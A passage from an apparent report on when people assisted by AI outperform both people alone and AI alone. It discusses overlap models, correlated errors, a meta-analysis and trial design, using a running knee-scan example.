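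At high overlap there is no such range. The person with advice always does worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, so the best policy is to withhold the advice until the AI is better than she is and then let it decide. With these numbers, high overlap starts at three quarters. In general, it starts at 1/2 + h/(2(b + h)).

Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way, the AI deciding alone must eventually outperform a person deciding with its help. The second condition is important because, in the same model, a person who accounts for the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's never does worse than the AI alone. Training people to recognise shared evidence would therefore change the conclusion, as would building an AI that reports only what they are likely to have missed.

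They also argue that overlap is fairly stable within a field. If a better AI draws more evidence from the same sources, the proportion of that evidence the person already has stays about the same. A new kind of sensor, or a change in what doctors look at, would alter the overlap.

The model is purely theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real fields to later work, so hospitals should not use 8 pieces or three quarters as a threshold. It also covers only one kind of error. The radiologists in the knee study mostly refused advice, and modeling people who give advice too little weight would require a different penalty. Even with these limits, the model supports the conclusion that a weak AI is most likely to do harm where experts already have most of its evidence.

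### How correlated errors limit the gain

Overlap is hard to observe, but a record of the person's and the AI's answers can be checked to see whether they tend to fail on the same cases. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people sort photographs, distorted to make the task difficult, into 16 categories such as bears, boats and ovens. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence of two people, two programs, or one person and one program.

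The correlation between a person and a program was about 0.4. Between two people it was about 0.7, and between two programs it was 0.65 to 0.75. To see what this is worth, let d₁ and d₂ measure how well each party separates the right category from a wrong one, and let ρ be the correlation. If the variance is the same for both, the ability of the pair is r, where

r² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

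With two categories, the formula of Steyvers and colleagues reduces to an accuracy of Φ(r/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For two parties that are each right 80% of the time, this gives a combined accuracy of 88% if they are uncorrelated, 84% at a correlation of 0.4 and 82% at 0.7.

A less accurate partner can therefore help more than a more accurate one. Pairing the same person with an AI that is right only 75% of the time, at a correlation of 0.4, gives an accuracy of 82.1%. Pairing them with a second person who is right 80% of the time, at a correlation of 0.7, gives 81.9%. Steyvers and colleagues also found in their data that adding a program worse than a person sometimes helped more than adding another person.

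With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the pair reaches only 80.7%, and the second person is the better addition. Steyvers and colleagues compared 320 combinations of people and programs, and mixed pairs beat both two people and two programs only in a fairly narrow range where the person and the program had similar accuracy. They call this result "complementarity". A hospital that wants to know whether one radiologist with one AI can beat each of them alone has a less strict test to meet, so the narrow range doesn't apply to it directly.

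The more important difference for AI-assisted decisions is that a program combined the answers. It had estimated the correlation and each party's accuracy from pictures labeled with the correct category. The people and the image programs had also answered without seeing each other's work. A radiologist who makes the final decision herself is unlikely to weigh the evidence this well, so 84% is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction.

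The experiment also showed that it helps to ask people how sure they are. On the most distorted pictures, combining only the person's and the AI's answers gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding their confidence and correcting for the mistakes each tends to make raised it to 74.8%.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that for two-choice decisions scored by accuracy, no simple rule always combines a person's and an AI's probabilities safely, even if both report them honestly. This applies to averaging the two probabilities and to following whichever party is more confident.

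Peng and colleagues assume that the person and the AI are both calibrated, which means, for example, that 70% of the cases to which either gives a 70% probability turn out positive. They consider rules that make each decision using only the two probabilities, and call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the set of cases. They show that every reliable rule follows the same party every time, except possibly when the other party is completely certain.

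Their proof builds a set of cases on which any other rule fails. Applying their recipe to 34 knee scans gives this example:

| Radiologist's probability of a tear | AI's probability of a tear | Scans | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 3 | All intact |
| 80% | 40% | 3 | All intact |
| 40% | 100% | 2 | All torn |
| 100% | 40% | 2 | All torn |
| 100% | 80% | 12 | All torn |
| 80% | 100% | 12 | All torn |

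The radiologist and the AI are both calibrated. For instance, the radiologist reports 80% on 15 scans, and 12 of those knees are torn. If each answers "tear" whenever its probability is above 50%, each is right on 29 scans. Averaging the two probabilities and following the more confident party both give "tear" on every scan. Each rule is right on only 28 scans, one fewer than the radiologist or the AI alone.

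The problem is in the first two rows. A report of 80% is accurate on average, but not on the scans where the other party reports 40%. Someone with a joint record of the two parties' reports would see that this combination always means an intact knee, and could get all 34 scans right. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires either such a record or some assurance that the two parties err independently.

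The theorem shows that calibration alone can't guarantee complementarity. It doesn't show that complementarity is impossible, or even unusual, so Campagner and colleagues overstate the result when they write that synergy is generally impossible for rules that depend only on the parties' accuracies. The theorem doesn't cover decisions that use information missing from both probabilities, such as details of a case that a radiologist can see. It also doesn't cover every measure of success. With squared error in place of accuracy, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two choices.

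The broken-leg case fits the theorem's exception for certainty. A calibrated person who is completely certain is right whatever the AI reports, so she can safely override it. The theorem doesn't guarantee this if she is only 95% sure. One workable arrangement is therefore to let the AI decide by default and have the person step in only for obvious errors.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a person who always chooses between her own answer and the AI's can never achieve complementarity. This does not contradict Campagner and colleagues, because the two papers use different benchmarks. Ferrario compares the final decisions with the better of the two answers on each case, which for the 100 scans is the ceiling of 92. Campagner and colleagues compare them with the better party overall, which scores 80. Ferrario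 accepts both benchmarks as legitimate and recommends the stricter one where individual errors matter, as in diagnosis. For a hospital that must choose between the pair and the AI alone, however, the relevant benchmark is still 80.

Ferrario extends the result to probabilities, for any rule whose output lies between the person's and the AI's reports. Averaging two reports of 80% gives 80%, even when the reports rest on independent evidence that together justifies 94%. To do better than both reports, a rule must be able to give a probability outside their range.

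Numerical estimates don't have this problem, as the house valuation showed. For squared error, Ferrario derives the best fixed weight to put on the person's estimate. Summed over past cases, it is

weight = Σ (AI − person)(AI − truth) / Σ (AI − person)²

or the nearest limit if this falls below 0 or above 1. For the house that sold for 300,000, with estimates of 280,000 from the appraiser and 330,000 from the AI, the weight is (50 × 30)/50², or 0.6, and the combined estimate is exactly 300,000. A single house can always be fitted this way. Over a long record, the appraiser earns a large weight only if her estimates usually differ from the AI's in the direction of the true price.

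### What to estimate from pilot data

A pilot should start with cases whose true state is known or soon will be. The people and the AI judge them separately, and the people state how confident they are. It is important to record the two answers to each case together, because two overall accuracies don't show who is right when the parties disagree. In the knee example, the 32 disagreements might divide like this:

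| Radiologist's first answer | AI's answer | Scans | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tear | No tear | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| No tear | Tear | 18 | 3 | 15 |

The AI is right in most disagreements overall, but the radiologist is usually right when she sees a tear that the AI doesn't. Following her on those 14 scans and the AI on the other 18 disagreements gives 60 + 9 + 15 = 84 correct answers, compared with 80 for the AI alone. That gain requires only her answers, before taking into account her confidence or what she knows about the patient.

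*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general method. An analyst fits one model that predicts the true state from the person's decisions, and another that predicts it from those decisions and the AI's output together. For each case, the analyst finds the choice with the highest expected payoff under each model. The difference between the average payoffs of the two sets of choices is the value the AI adds to the person. Starting from the AI's output and adding the person's decisions gives the value the person adds to the AI. The method uses whatever payoffs the hospital chooses, and works with confidence ratings or written reports as well as simple answers. Guo and colleagues warn that the analyst must test the models on cases not used to fit them and check that their probabilities are calibrated.

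A hundred scans are too few to show whether the radiologist is usually right in one kind of disagreement with the AI. The radiologist was right in 9 of 14 such disagreements, and the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 39% to 84%. If the observed share stayed the same, the hospital would need about 47 such disagreements, or some 340 scans, before the whole interval lay above one half.

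Guo and colleagues also tested whether the added value predicts which AI will help people more. They built two AIs that predicted house prices about equally well, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two features that participants couldn't interpret because they were labeled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y". This AI added about 75% more to people's own estimates, measured by squared error. The 421 participants first priced houses alone and then revised their estimates with one of the AIs. Their average error fell by 6.2 percentage points with the AI that added more and by 6.0 points with the other. This matched the predicted ranking, but the difference was small and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The difference was larger when an explanation highlighted the features through which the AI added most to people's own judgment, with error falling by 6.9 points and 5.3 points respectively.

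The estimate therefore also depends on how much of the potential value people realise. Guo and colleagues found a larger shortfall when they analysed earlier data on people trying to spot fake videos. An AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available in the task, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. With the AI's help, people's judgments contained only about 30%.

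The pilot should therefore also show the advice to a few people and record how often they keep their own answer when it is right and when it is wrong. If radiologists end up with the right answer on 67% of the scans that only they had right and 50% of those that only the AI had right, the hospital can expect them to get about 78 scans in 100 right. The joint record shows that 84 is possible, so training or a better display could recover at most about six more scans using only the two answers. If the ceiling were 81, even perfect use of the two answers would gain only one scan in 100 over the AI alone.

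## What past experiments found on average

A hospital that has not yet run a pilot can start from the results of earlier experiments. The broadest summary for decisions of this kind is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pools many studies. It found augmentation on average, meaning that people with AI did better than people alone. It did not find complementarity on average, which would require the combination to do better than both people alone and AI alone. However, results differed so much between experiments that the average alone is a poor prediction for any one hospital.

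### Pooling the experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, in English and about an original experiment in which people worked on a task with an AI. It also had to report how well the people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together, with enough detail to calculate the spread of the scores. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 results, because many researchers tested several forms of support or used several measures of performance.

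Vaccaro and colleagues put these results on one scale by converting each to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual participants' scores, with a correction for small samples. If radiologists average 72% alone and 78% with advice, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, g is about 6/10, or 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

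Converting g back to percentage points requires the standard deviation of participants' scores, which depends partly on how many cases each person judges. Suppose all participants would be right 75% of the time in the long run. By chance alone, their scores would have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points on 15 images, but only 2 on 500. A gain of two percentage points would then be a g of about 0.2 with 15 images and 1.0 with 500. The studies in the meta-analysis used from 15 to 500 images, and the meta-analysis doesn't account for this when weighting their results.

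Results from the same experiment often share a control group, so treating all 370 as independent would exaggerate the evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues used a three-level model instead. For result i in experiment j,

g_ij = μ + u_j + w_ij + e_ij

where μ is the overall average, u_j is how far the experiment departs from it, w_ij is how far this result departs from the rest of its experiment, and e_ij is sampling error.

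### The averages

| Person with AI compared with | Results | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone (augmentation) | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 370 | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two (complementarity) | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

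The average gain for augmentation may be somewhat too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for complementarity. They add that a preference for publishing successes would have raised the complementarity average, so this preference is unlikely to explain why that average was a loss.

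Across all the experiments, people with AI did not do significantly worse than the AI alone. They did worse only when compared with whichever did better in each experiment, the people alone or the AI alone. An organisation could avoid that loss by using only the better of the two, but it would have to know in advance which one that was.

The interval for creation tasks includes zero, so those experiments don't establish complementarity, although their average was significantly higher than that for decisions. Among decision tasks, the average was −0.53 for choices between two options, such as "tear" or "no tear", and −0.81 for numerical estimates. For choices among several categories it was 0.11, which is not distinguishable from zero.

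Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the complementarity results. The rest reflects real differences between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. If these differences follow a bell curve, the true effect in 95% of settings lies between −2.4 and 1.9. People with AI were more accurate than both people alone and AI alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 decision results that used accuracy as the measure.

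### Who was better alone

The best predictor of complementarity was whether the person or the AI was better alone. The average g was 0.46 in the 121 results where people were better and −0.54 in the 249 where the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). One task was to find fake hotel reviews, and the other was to classify images of birds. The AI was equally accurate in both.

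| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Malone gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The figures fit it. Suppose the people reading hotel reviews had no idea when the AI was right, and simply followed it in 78% of their disagreements. Their expected accuracy would be

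55 + 0.78 × (73 − 55) = 69%

which is the score they got. Following the AI at random on the bird images would give a score somewhere between 73% and 81%, depending on how often people did it. If participants chose between their own answer and the AI's, they could only have reached 90% by telling good advice from bad.

Two tasks can't establish a general rule. Some participants also saw descriptions of how the AI performed on particular types of case, which Cabrera and colleagues found could raise accuracy.

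### How much follows from the baseline

The contrast between 0.46 and −0.54 mixes a difference in how people performed with a change in the score they had to beat, since the two standards coincide where the person is better. One of the paper's reviewers, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, asked for a breakdown that makes this visible. Vaccaro and colleagues supplied it from separate models, so the figures differ slightly from those above:

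| Better alone | Gain over the person | Gain over the better party |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| Person | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Advice helped people more where the AI alone did better than people alone. The last column is negative there because it compares people with advice to the AI alone rather than to people alone. With advice, people scored 0.73 standard deviations higher than without it, but still 0.53 below the AI. The AI was therefore roughly 1.3 standard deviations ahead of people alone, and its advice closed a little over half of that gap.

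This weakens the case for the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, because the average could be negative even if people corrected strong and weak AIs equally well. The 0.39 where people were more accurate than the AI is more informative, because a less accurate adviser could easily have misled them, and on average it didn't.

### The better of two noisy scores

Taking the higher of two measured scores as the baseline also introduces a bias. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will usually put one of them ahead, and the comparison uses that higher score. The baseline is therefore too high on average, which makes the person and AI working together look worse than they are.

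If the two parties are equally good, this bias is about 0.4 times the standard error of the difference between their scores. With 50 people in the unaided group and an AI whose accuracy is known exactly, the standard error is 1/√50, or 0.14 standard deviations, and the bias is about 0.06. With 20 people, the bias is about 0.09. The bias is close to zero once the true difference between the parties is twice the standard error. Noise of this kind could explain some of the average loss of 0.23, but probably not most of it, and very little of the loss where the AI was much better than the people.

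### The choice of tasks

The average loss depends heavily on how often researchers happened to pick tasks that suited the AI. In two thirds of the results, the AI alone did better than people alone. The average effect was −0.54 in that group and 0.46 in the rest. Weighting these by the number of results in each group gives −0.21, close to the published average. An even split would have given −0.04.

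Another reviewer made a similar objection to the first version of the paper. The reviewer wrote that researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well, so combinations of people and AI will rarely beat the AI alone on average. The reviewer also argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved mainly to catch rare and serious errors, which an average doesn't capture. In Nature Human Behaviour's record of the exchange, Vaccaro and colleagues agree that such errors matter. They added a comparison with people alone and a recommendation that future researchers weigh errors by their severity. These changes couldn't supply data that the original experimenters hadn't collected, so the meta-analysis can't show whether people caught the AI's most dangerous mistakes.

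The settings were narrow too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers and found that every result came from a laboratory or online experiment rather than ordinary work. The inclusion rules also left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone.

The complementarity average rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023, though *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2022–23 studies show no overall effect in either direction. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may have become better at designing for complementarity. However, the apparent improvement might also reflect a change in the mix of studies, with later researchers more often pairing people with an AI weaker than they were. This would fit the fact that the gain over people alone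 changed little between 2020 and 2022, from 0.64 to 0.58, while the margin over the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82.

### Features that made no clear difference

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations, displayed confidence and type of participant had no significant effect on complementarity. It averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It averaged −0.12 when people saw the AI's confidence and −0.29 when they didn't. Experts and non-experts both averaged −0.23. Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, averaged −0.29, and all other participants averaged −0.14.

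They suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from comparing different experiments, which also varied in their tasks, participants and AIs. The intervals around the estimates are wide enough to include a useful benefit from showing confidence. An average over every kind of explanation also can't show whether a particular kind helps with a particular decision.

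### Little chance to learn

Berger and colleagues think the meta-analysis gives too pessimistic a picture because the participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and 30 cases. Researchers told participants the right answer after they had decided (outcome feedback) in only 10 of the 74 studies.

They then compared complementarity with and without it. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of the intervals above.

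| Results | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Across all results, the evidence that feedback makes a difference was weak. The data were only 2.4 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. Among results with explanations, the data were 21 times as likely. Without explanations, the evidence was slightly against any effect of feedback. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes.

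The ratio of 21 is high, but only 24 results combined explanations with feedback. According to the supplement by Berger and colleagues, at least 36 of the 98 results with feedback came from a single paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, so something else about that paper could be responsible for the effect. They checked for other causes by adding the original meta-analysis's moderators to the model one at a time. The effect kept the same direction, but this check can't rule out a difference that nobody recorded. No researchers in the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and Berger and colleagues say that experiments with this random assignment are needed before anyone can claim a causal effect.

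Berger and colleagues found more direct signs of learning in three studies with records of individual cases. Over time, participants agreed more with a better AI, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. Such signals may be hard to get in a hospital, where a radiologist might learn only weeks later, or never, whether a ligament was torn. The researchers acknowledge that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

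### Newer experiments

All the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis predate current AI models, and few involved generative AI. Sixty-five of the results came from experiments in which researchers simulated the AI instead of using a working one.

Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find the papers and extract the data for *AutoAnalysis*, their synthesis of experiments on generative AI. The 420 papers include work on writing, programming and education as well as diagnosis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second average comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters did not measure the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 8 of the 54 experiments behind it as outliers, the loss shrank to −0.20.

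Reassuringly, the pattern recurred in an almost entirely different set of studies. So did the finding that people gain more from an AI that performs better than they do. But some earlier null results did not recur. In the new set, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and crowdworkers gained less than other participants.

Results were also better by both standards when people and the AI divided the work, but the 2024 meta-analysis included only three such experiments. In one, an AI handled the images it was predicted to classify better than a person and passed the rest to people. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results were worse than summaries people wrote by themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer findings on explanations, participants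 and division of labour as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

The automation also adds some uncertainty. A second AI agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong numbers in a sample of 30 papers. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each step, but no independent reviewer has. The pooled measures include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so −0.35 is not an estimate for decisions with a right answer. Because only peer-reviewed papers qualify, the models they tested are often much less advanced than those on sale.

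### A starting expectation

A hospital that knows whether its doctors or the AI are more accurate can still use the 2024 figures for a first guess. The shares below are rough calculations from the averages and the spread between experiments, again assuming a bell curve.

| Better alone | Chance that people with AI beat people alone | Chance that they beat both |
|---|---|---|
| AI | About 90% | About 30% |
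| Person | About 70% | About 70% |

If radiologists are right 72% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, closing a little over half of the gap would make the radiologists right about 77% of the time with the AI's help. If the radiologists were instead more accurate than the AI, and their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.39 would mean a gain of about four points.

These guesses apply to people using unfamiliar advice in short experiments, and they could be wrong in either direction for doctors who use a tool every day. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more decisions, and those decisions will move from the second row to the first. If people use advice as they did in these experiments, those with AI support will more often decide better than they would unaided, but worse than the AI alone.

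## Designing a fair comparison

A hospital can make a first guess from the averages of past experiments, but it needs a trial to find out whether AI advice helps its own doctors with its own cases. Several ordinary choices in a trial's design can change the result even if people use the advice in the same way.

### What to compare

A trial needs three scores on the same cases: the person alone, the AI alone and the person with the AI. Researchers can easily get the AI's score by running the AI on every case and storing its answers, even where participants don't see them. They should use the settings that a hospital would use, such as the probability threshold for reporting a tear.

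People working without AI should have everything else they would have at work. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history reduced the average gap between their judgments and a specialist panel's by 4%, while the AI's probabilities made no significant difference on average. A trial without the history would have understated how well radiologists perform without AI.

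Researchers can calculate a fourth score without recruiting anyone, by combining each person's unaided answer with the AI's in a formula. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the best such combination as its benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that an X-ray with an abnormality gets a higher probability than one without. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists, and a simple formula that combined the AI's and radiologists' probabilities scored 0.88. Together, the two contained enough information for most radiologists to improve. Without this score, readers could have concluded that the radiologists didn't improve because the AI had nothing to add.

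### Assigning people and cases

The simplest method is to assign each participant at random to work either with or without the advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) prefers it partly because participants who experience both conditions may guess what the researcher is testing and change their behaviour. The disadvantage is that radiologists differ a lot in skill, so the groups have to be large. Agarwal and colleagues paid $7.50 to $13 per case and found this too expensive. They had each radiologist work under several conditions instead, using three designs:

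| What each radiologist did | Radiologists | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged 15 new patients in each of four conditions, in random order | 159 | Nobody sees a patient twice | No comparison of one person's answers to the same case |
| Judged the same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | 33 | Compares the same person on the same case | Radiologists may remember the AI's earlier advice |
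| Judged 50 patients without the AI, then again with it | 35 | The advice can't affect the unaided answers | A second look may change an answer by itself |

The two-week gap seems to have kept the AI's predictions from influencing later sessions. Radiologists' estimates moved toward the AI's probability when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Agarwal and colleagues also found no sign that the order of the conditions affected accuracy. The radiologists did get faster with practice, which would bias a comparison of speed if everyone worked without the AI first.

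### Answer first or advice at once

Researchers can count how often people change their answers after seeing AI advice only if they collect an initial answer first. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an initial answer and 4 showed the advice from the start (some did both). Two experiments tested whether asking for an initial answer changes how people treat the advice.

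*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two procedures among 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's.

| | Advice at once | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
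| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice revised only 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with it. Those who saw the advice at once followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong, so the two groups' overall accuracy hardly differed. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a small difference.

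*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) found a much larger difference, in favour of answering first. The study gave 130 online participants two well-known puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. Participants without help got 33% right, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those who could answer alone before consulting it got 67%. But participants had to click on a prepared question to get help, and those who answered first clicked about twice as often. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helps people reject bad advice.

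Answering first made the veterinary radiologists less likely to follow the AI and the puzzle solvers more likely to consult it, so researchers can't apply a standard correction for the procedure. The main comparison should follow the order the hospital plans to use, with unaided answers collected from a control group or in a separate session. If the hospital hasn't settled on an order, the trial can test both.

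### Which cases, and how often the AI is wrong

The AI is right on 80 of the 100 knee scans in the example. Of those 80, the radiologist gets 60 right without advice and 70 with it. Of the 20 scans the AI gets wrong, she gets 12 right without advice and 8 with it.

Now suppose the researchers add 20 more scans on which the AI is wrong, and she does as well on them as on the other 20. Out of 120 scans, the AI gets 80 right (67%), the radiologist alone 84 (70%) and the radiologist with advice 86 (72%). The trial now finds complementarity, although she uses the advice exactly as before. If *e* is the share of scans on which the AI is wrong, the scores in percent are:

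person alone: 75 − 15*e*

AI alone: 100 − 100*e*

person with AI: 87.5 − 47.5*e*

| AI wrong on | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 90% | 83% | Augmentation only |
| 20% | 72% | 80% | 78% | Augmentation only |
| 33% | 70% | 67% | 72% | Complementarity |
| 50% | 68% | 50% | 64% | The advice does harm |

With these habits, she achieves complementarity whenever the AI is wrong on between 24% and 38% of the scans. A researcher who chooses the AI's error rate therefore also determines whether the study finds complementarity.

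The safest way to avoid this is to draw cases at random from the hospital's own records. If AI errors are too rare to study that way, researchers can add more cases where the AI is wrong, then weight the scores to match the real error rate. If the AI is actually wrong on 10% of scans, for example, the weighted score is 0.9 × 87.5 + 0.1 × 40, or about 83%. Weighting assumes that the number of errors people see doesn't affect how they treat the advice. But someone who notices a mistake on one in three scans will probably trust the AI less than someone who notices a mistake on one in ten.

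Researchers used a simulated AI in 7 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Simulating the AI lets researchers set its error rate exactly, but they also have to decide which cases it gets wrong, and those errors may be easier or harder to spot than a real AI's.

The difficulty of the cases matters too. Fogliato and colleagues included many images on which specialists had disagreed, because they expected the AI to have more influence there. This suited their question, but their accuracy figures don't describe ordinary work. Accuracy is also a poor main outcome when findings are as rare as they were in this study. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time, which is better than either group and only one point below the AI.

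### Participants, pay and feedback

Paid volunteers are cheap enough for large samples, and the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants. Lai and colleagues point out that laypeople can easily take part in invented tasks, such as choosing medicines for aliens, and that these tasks let researchers control outside influences, but the results may not carry over to real decisions. Studies with volunteers are useful for testing whether instructions are clear, but they can't show how much radiologists would gain from AI support.

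Even professionals may work less carefully in a study than in their usual work. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this by comparing their participants' accuracy with that of the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and found no discernible difference.

Any bonus should follow the scoring rule used in the analysis. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists $120 if a randomly drawn number was larger than the radiologist's average squared error. Smaller errors gave a better chance of winning, so radiologists had the best chance if they reported the probabilities they believed. The bonus made no significant difference to the results, though it might for volunteers who have no professional reason to take care.

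Participants in a study should get the same feedback they would get at work. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants got feedback during practice but not during the test, which suits a job where people learn the correct answer late or never. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants got no feedback, and their use of the advice showed no trend over the session. If the hospital wants to know what effect feedback would have, researchers can vary it, as in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), where some participants learned after each question whether they and the AI had been right.

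A time limit makes sense only if people face one at work. Researchers should record how long decisions take either way, because extra time counts against any benefit from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues set no limit and found that the AI's advice slowed radiologists by about 4%.

### When people change during the trial

People may come to trust the AI more as they use it, or tire of its false alarms, or learn when it is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They recommend that researchers estimate four separate effects. Some invented accuracies on the 50th scan show how these differ:

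| Advice so far | Accuracy on scan 50 |
|---|---|
| Never | 72% |
| For the first time on scan 50 | 80% |
| On every scan, including scan 50 | 76% |
| On the first 49 scans, but not on scan 50 | 69% |

The *immediate effect* compares people who get advice for the first time with people who have never had it. Here it is 80 − 72, or +8 points. The *habituation effect* compares people who have had advice all along with those getting it for the first time. It is 76 − 80, or −4. The *global effect* compares people who have had advice all along with those who have never had it. It is the sum of the first two effects, or +4. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it. It is 69 − 72, or −3, which suggests that using the AI has weakened their skills.

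A trial that measured only the global effect would show a modest gain and miss that the advice was twice as useful at the start. The remedy also depends on the separate effects. If advice does harm at first but helps after some use, people need practice before they use it on real patients. If an initial gain fades, people may be accepting all the advice or ignoring all of it, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which.

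Many trials randomise by case, so the same doctor sees advice for some patients and not others. This is easy to arrange, for instance by odd and even record numbers, but it gives a biased estimate if doctors' behaviour changes as they use the AI. Suppose that constant use would eventually make radiologists 20 percentage points more likely to agree with an AI that is right 80% of the time. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, the extra agreement is equally likely whether the advice is right or wrong, so it would raise accuracy by 20 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 12 points. Radiologists who see the advice on only half of their scans get half the exposure and gain only 6 points, so the trial understates the long-run effect by 6 points. If radiologists instead start to ignore the AI after seeing its mistakes, the trial overstates the effect.

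Randomising by person avoids the bias and is the most efficient way to estimate the global effect, but it can't separate the other three effects. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" to separate them, in which some people always have the advice, some never do, and others start or stop at different points. Comparing late starters with people who have never had the advice gives the immediate effect, and comparing people who have just stopped with that same group gives the skilling effect.

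The new design needs many decision-makers. In simulations where agreement grew with use, by up to 20 points, its total error was smaller than that of randomising by case only if there were at least about 175 decision-makers. With a 10-point rise, it needed about 833. Few hospitals could recruit that many radiologists. Wang and Baiocchi also warn that colleagues may influence one another's opinion of the AI, in which case researchers may have to randomise whole departments or hospitals.

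### Analysing the answers

If 20 radiologists each judge 60 scans with and without advice, the trial has 1,200 pairs of answers, but they are not 1,200 independent pieces of evidence. Some radiologists benefit more from advice than others, and some scans are ones on which the AI misleads nearly everyone. For *P* people who all judge the same *C* cases, the standard error of the average gain is

√( *s*ₚ²/*P* + *s*꜀²/*C* + *s*ᵣ²/(*P* × *C*) )

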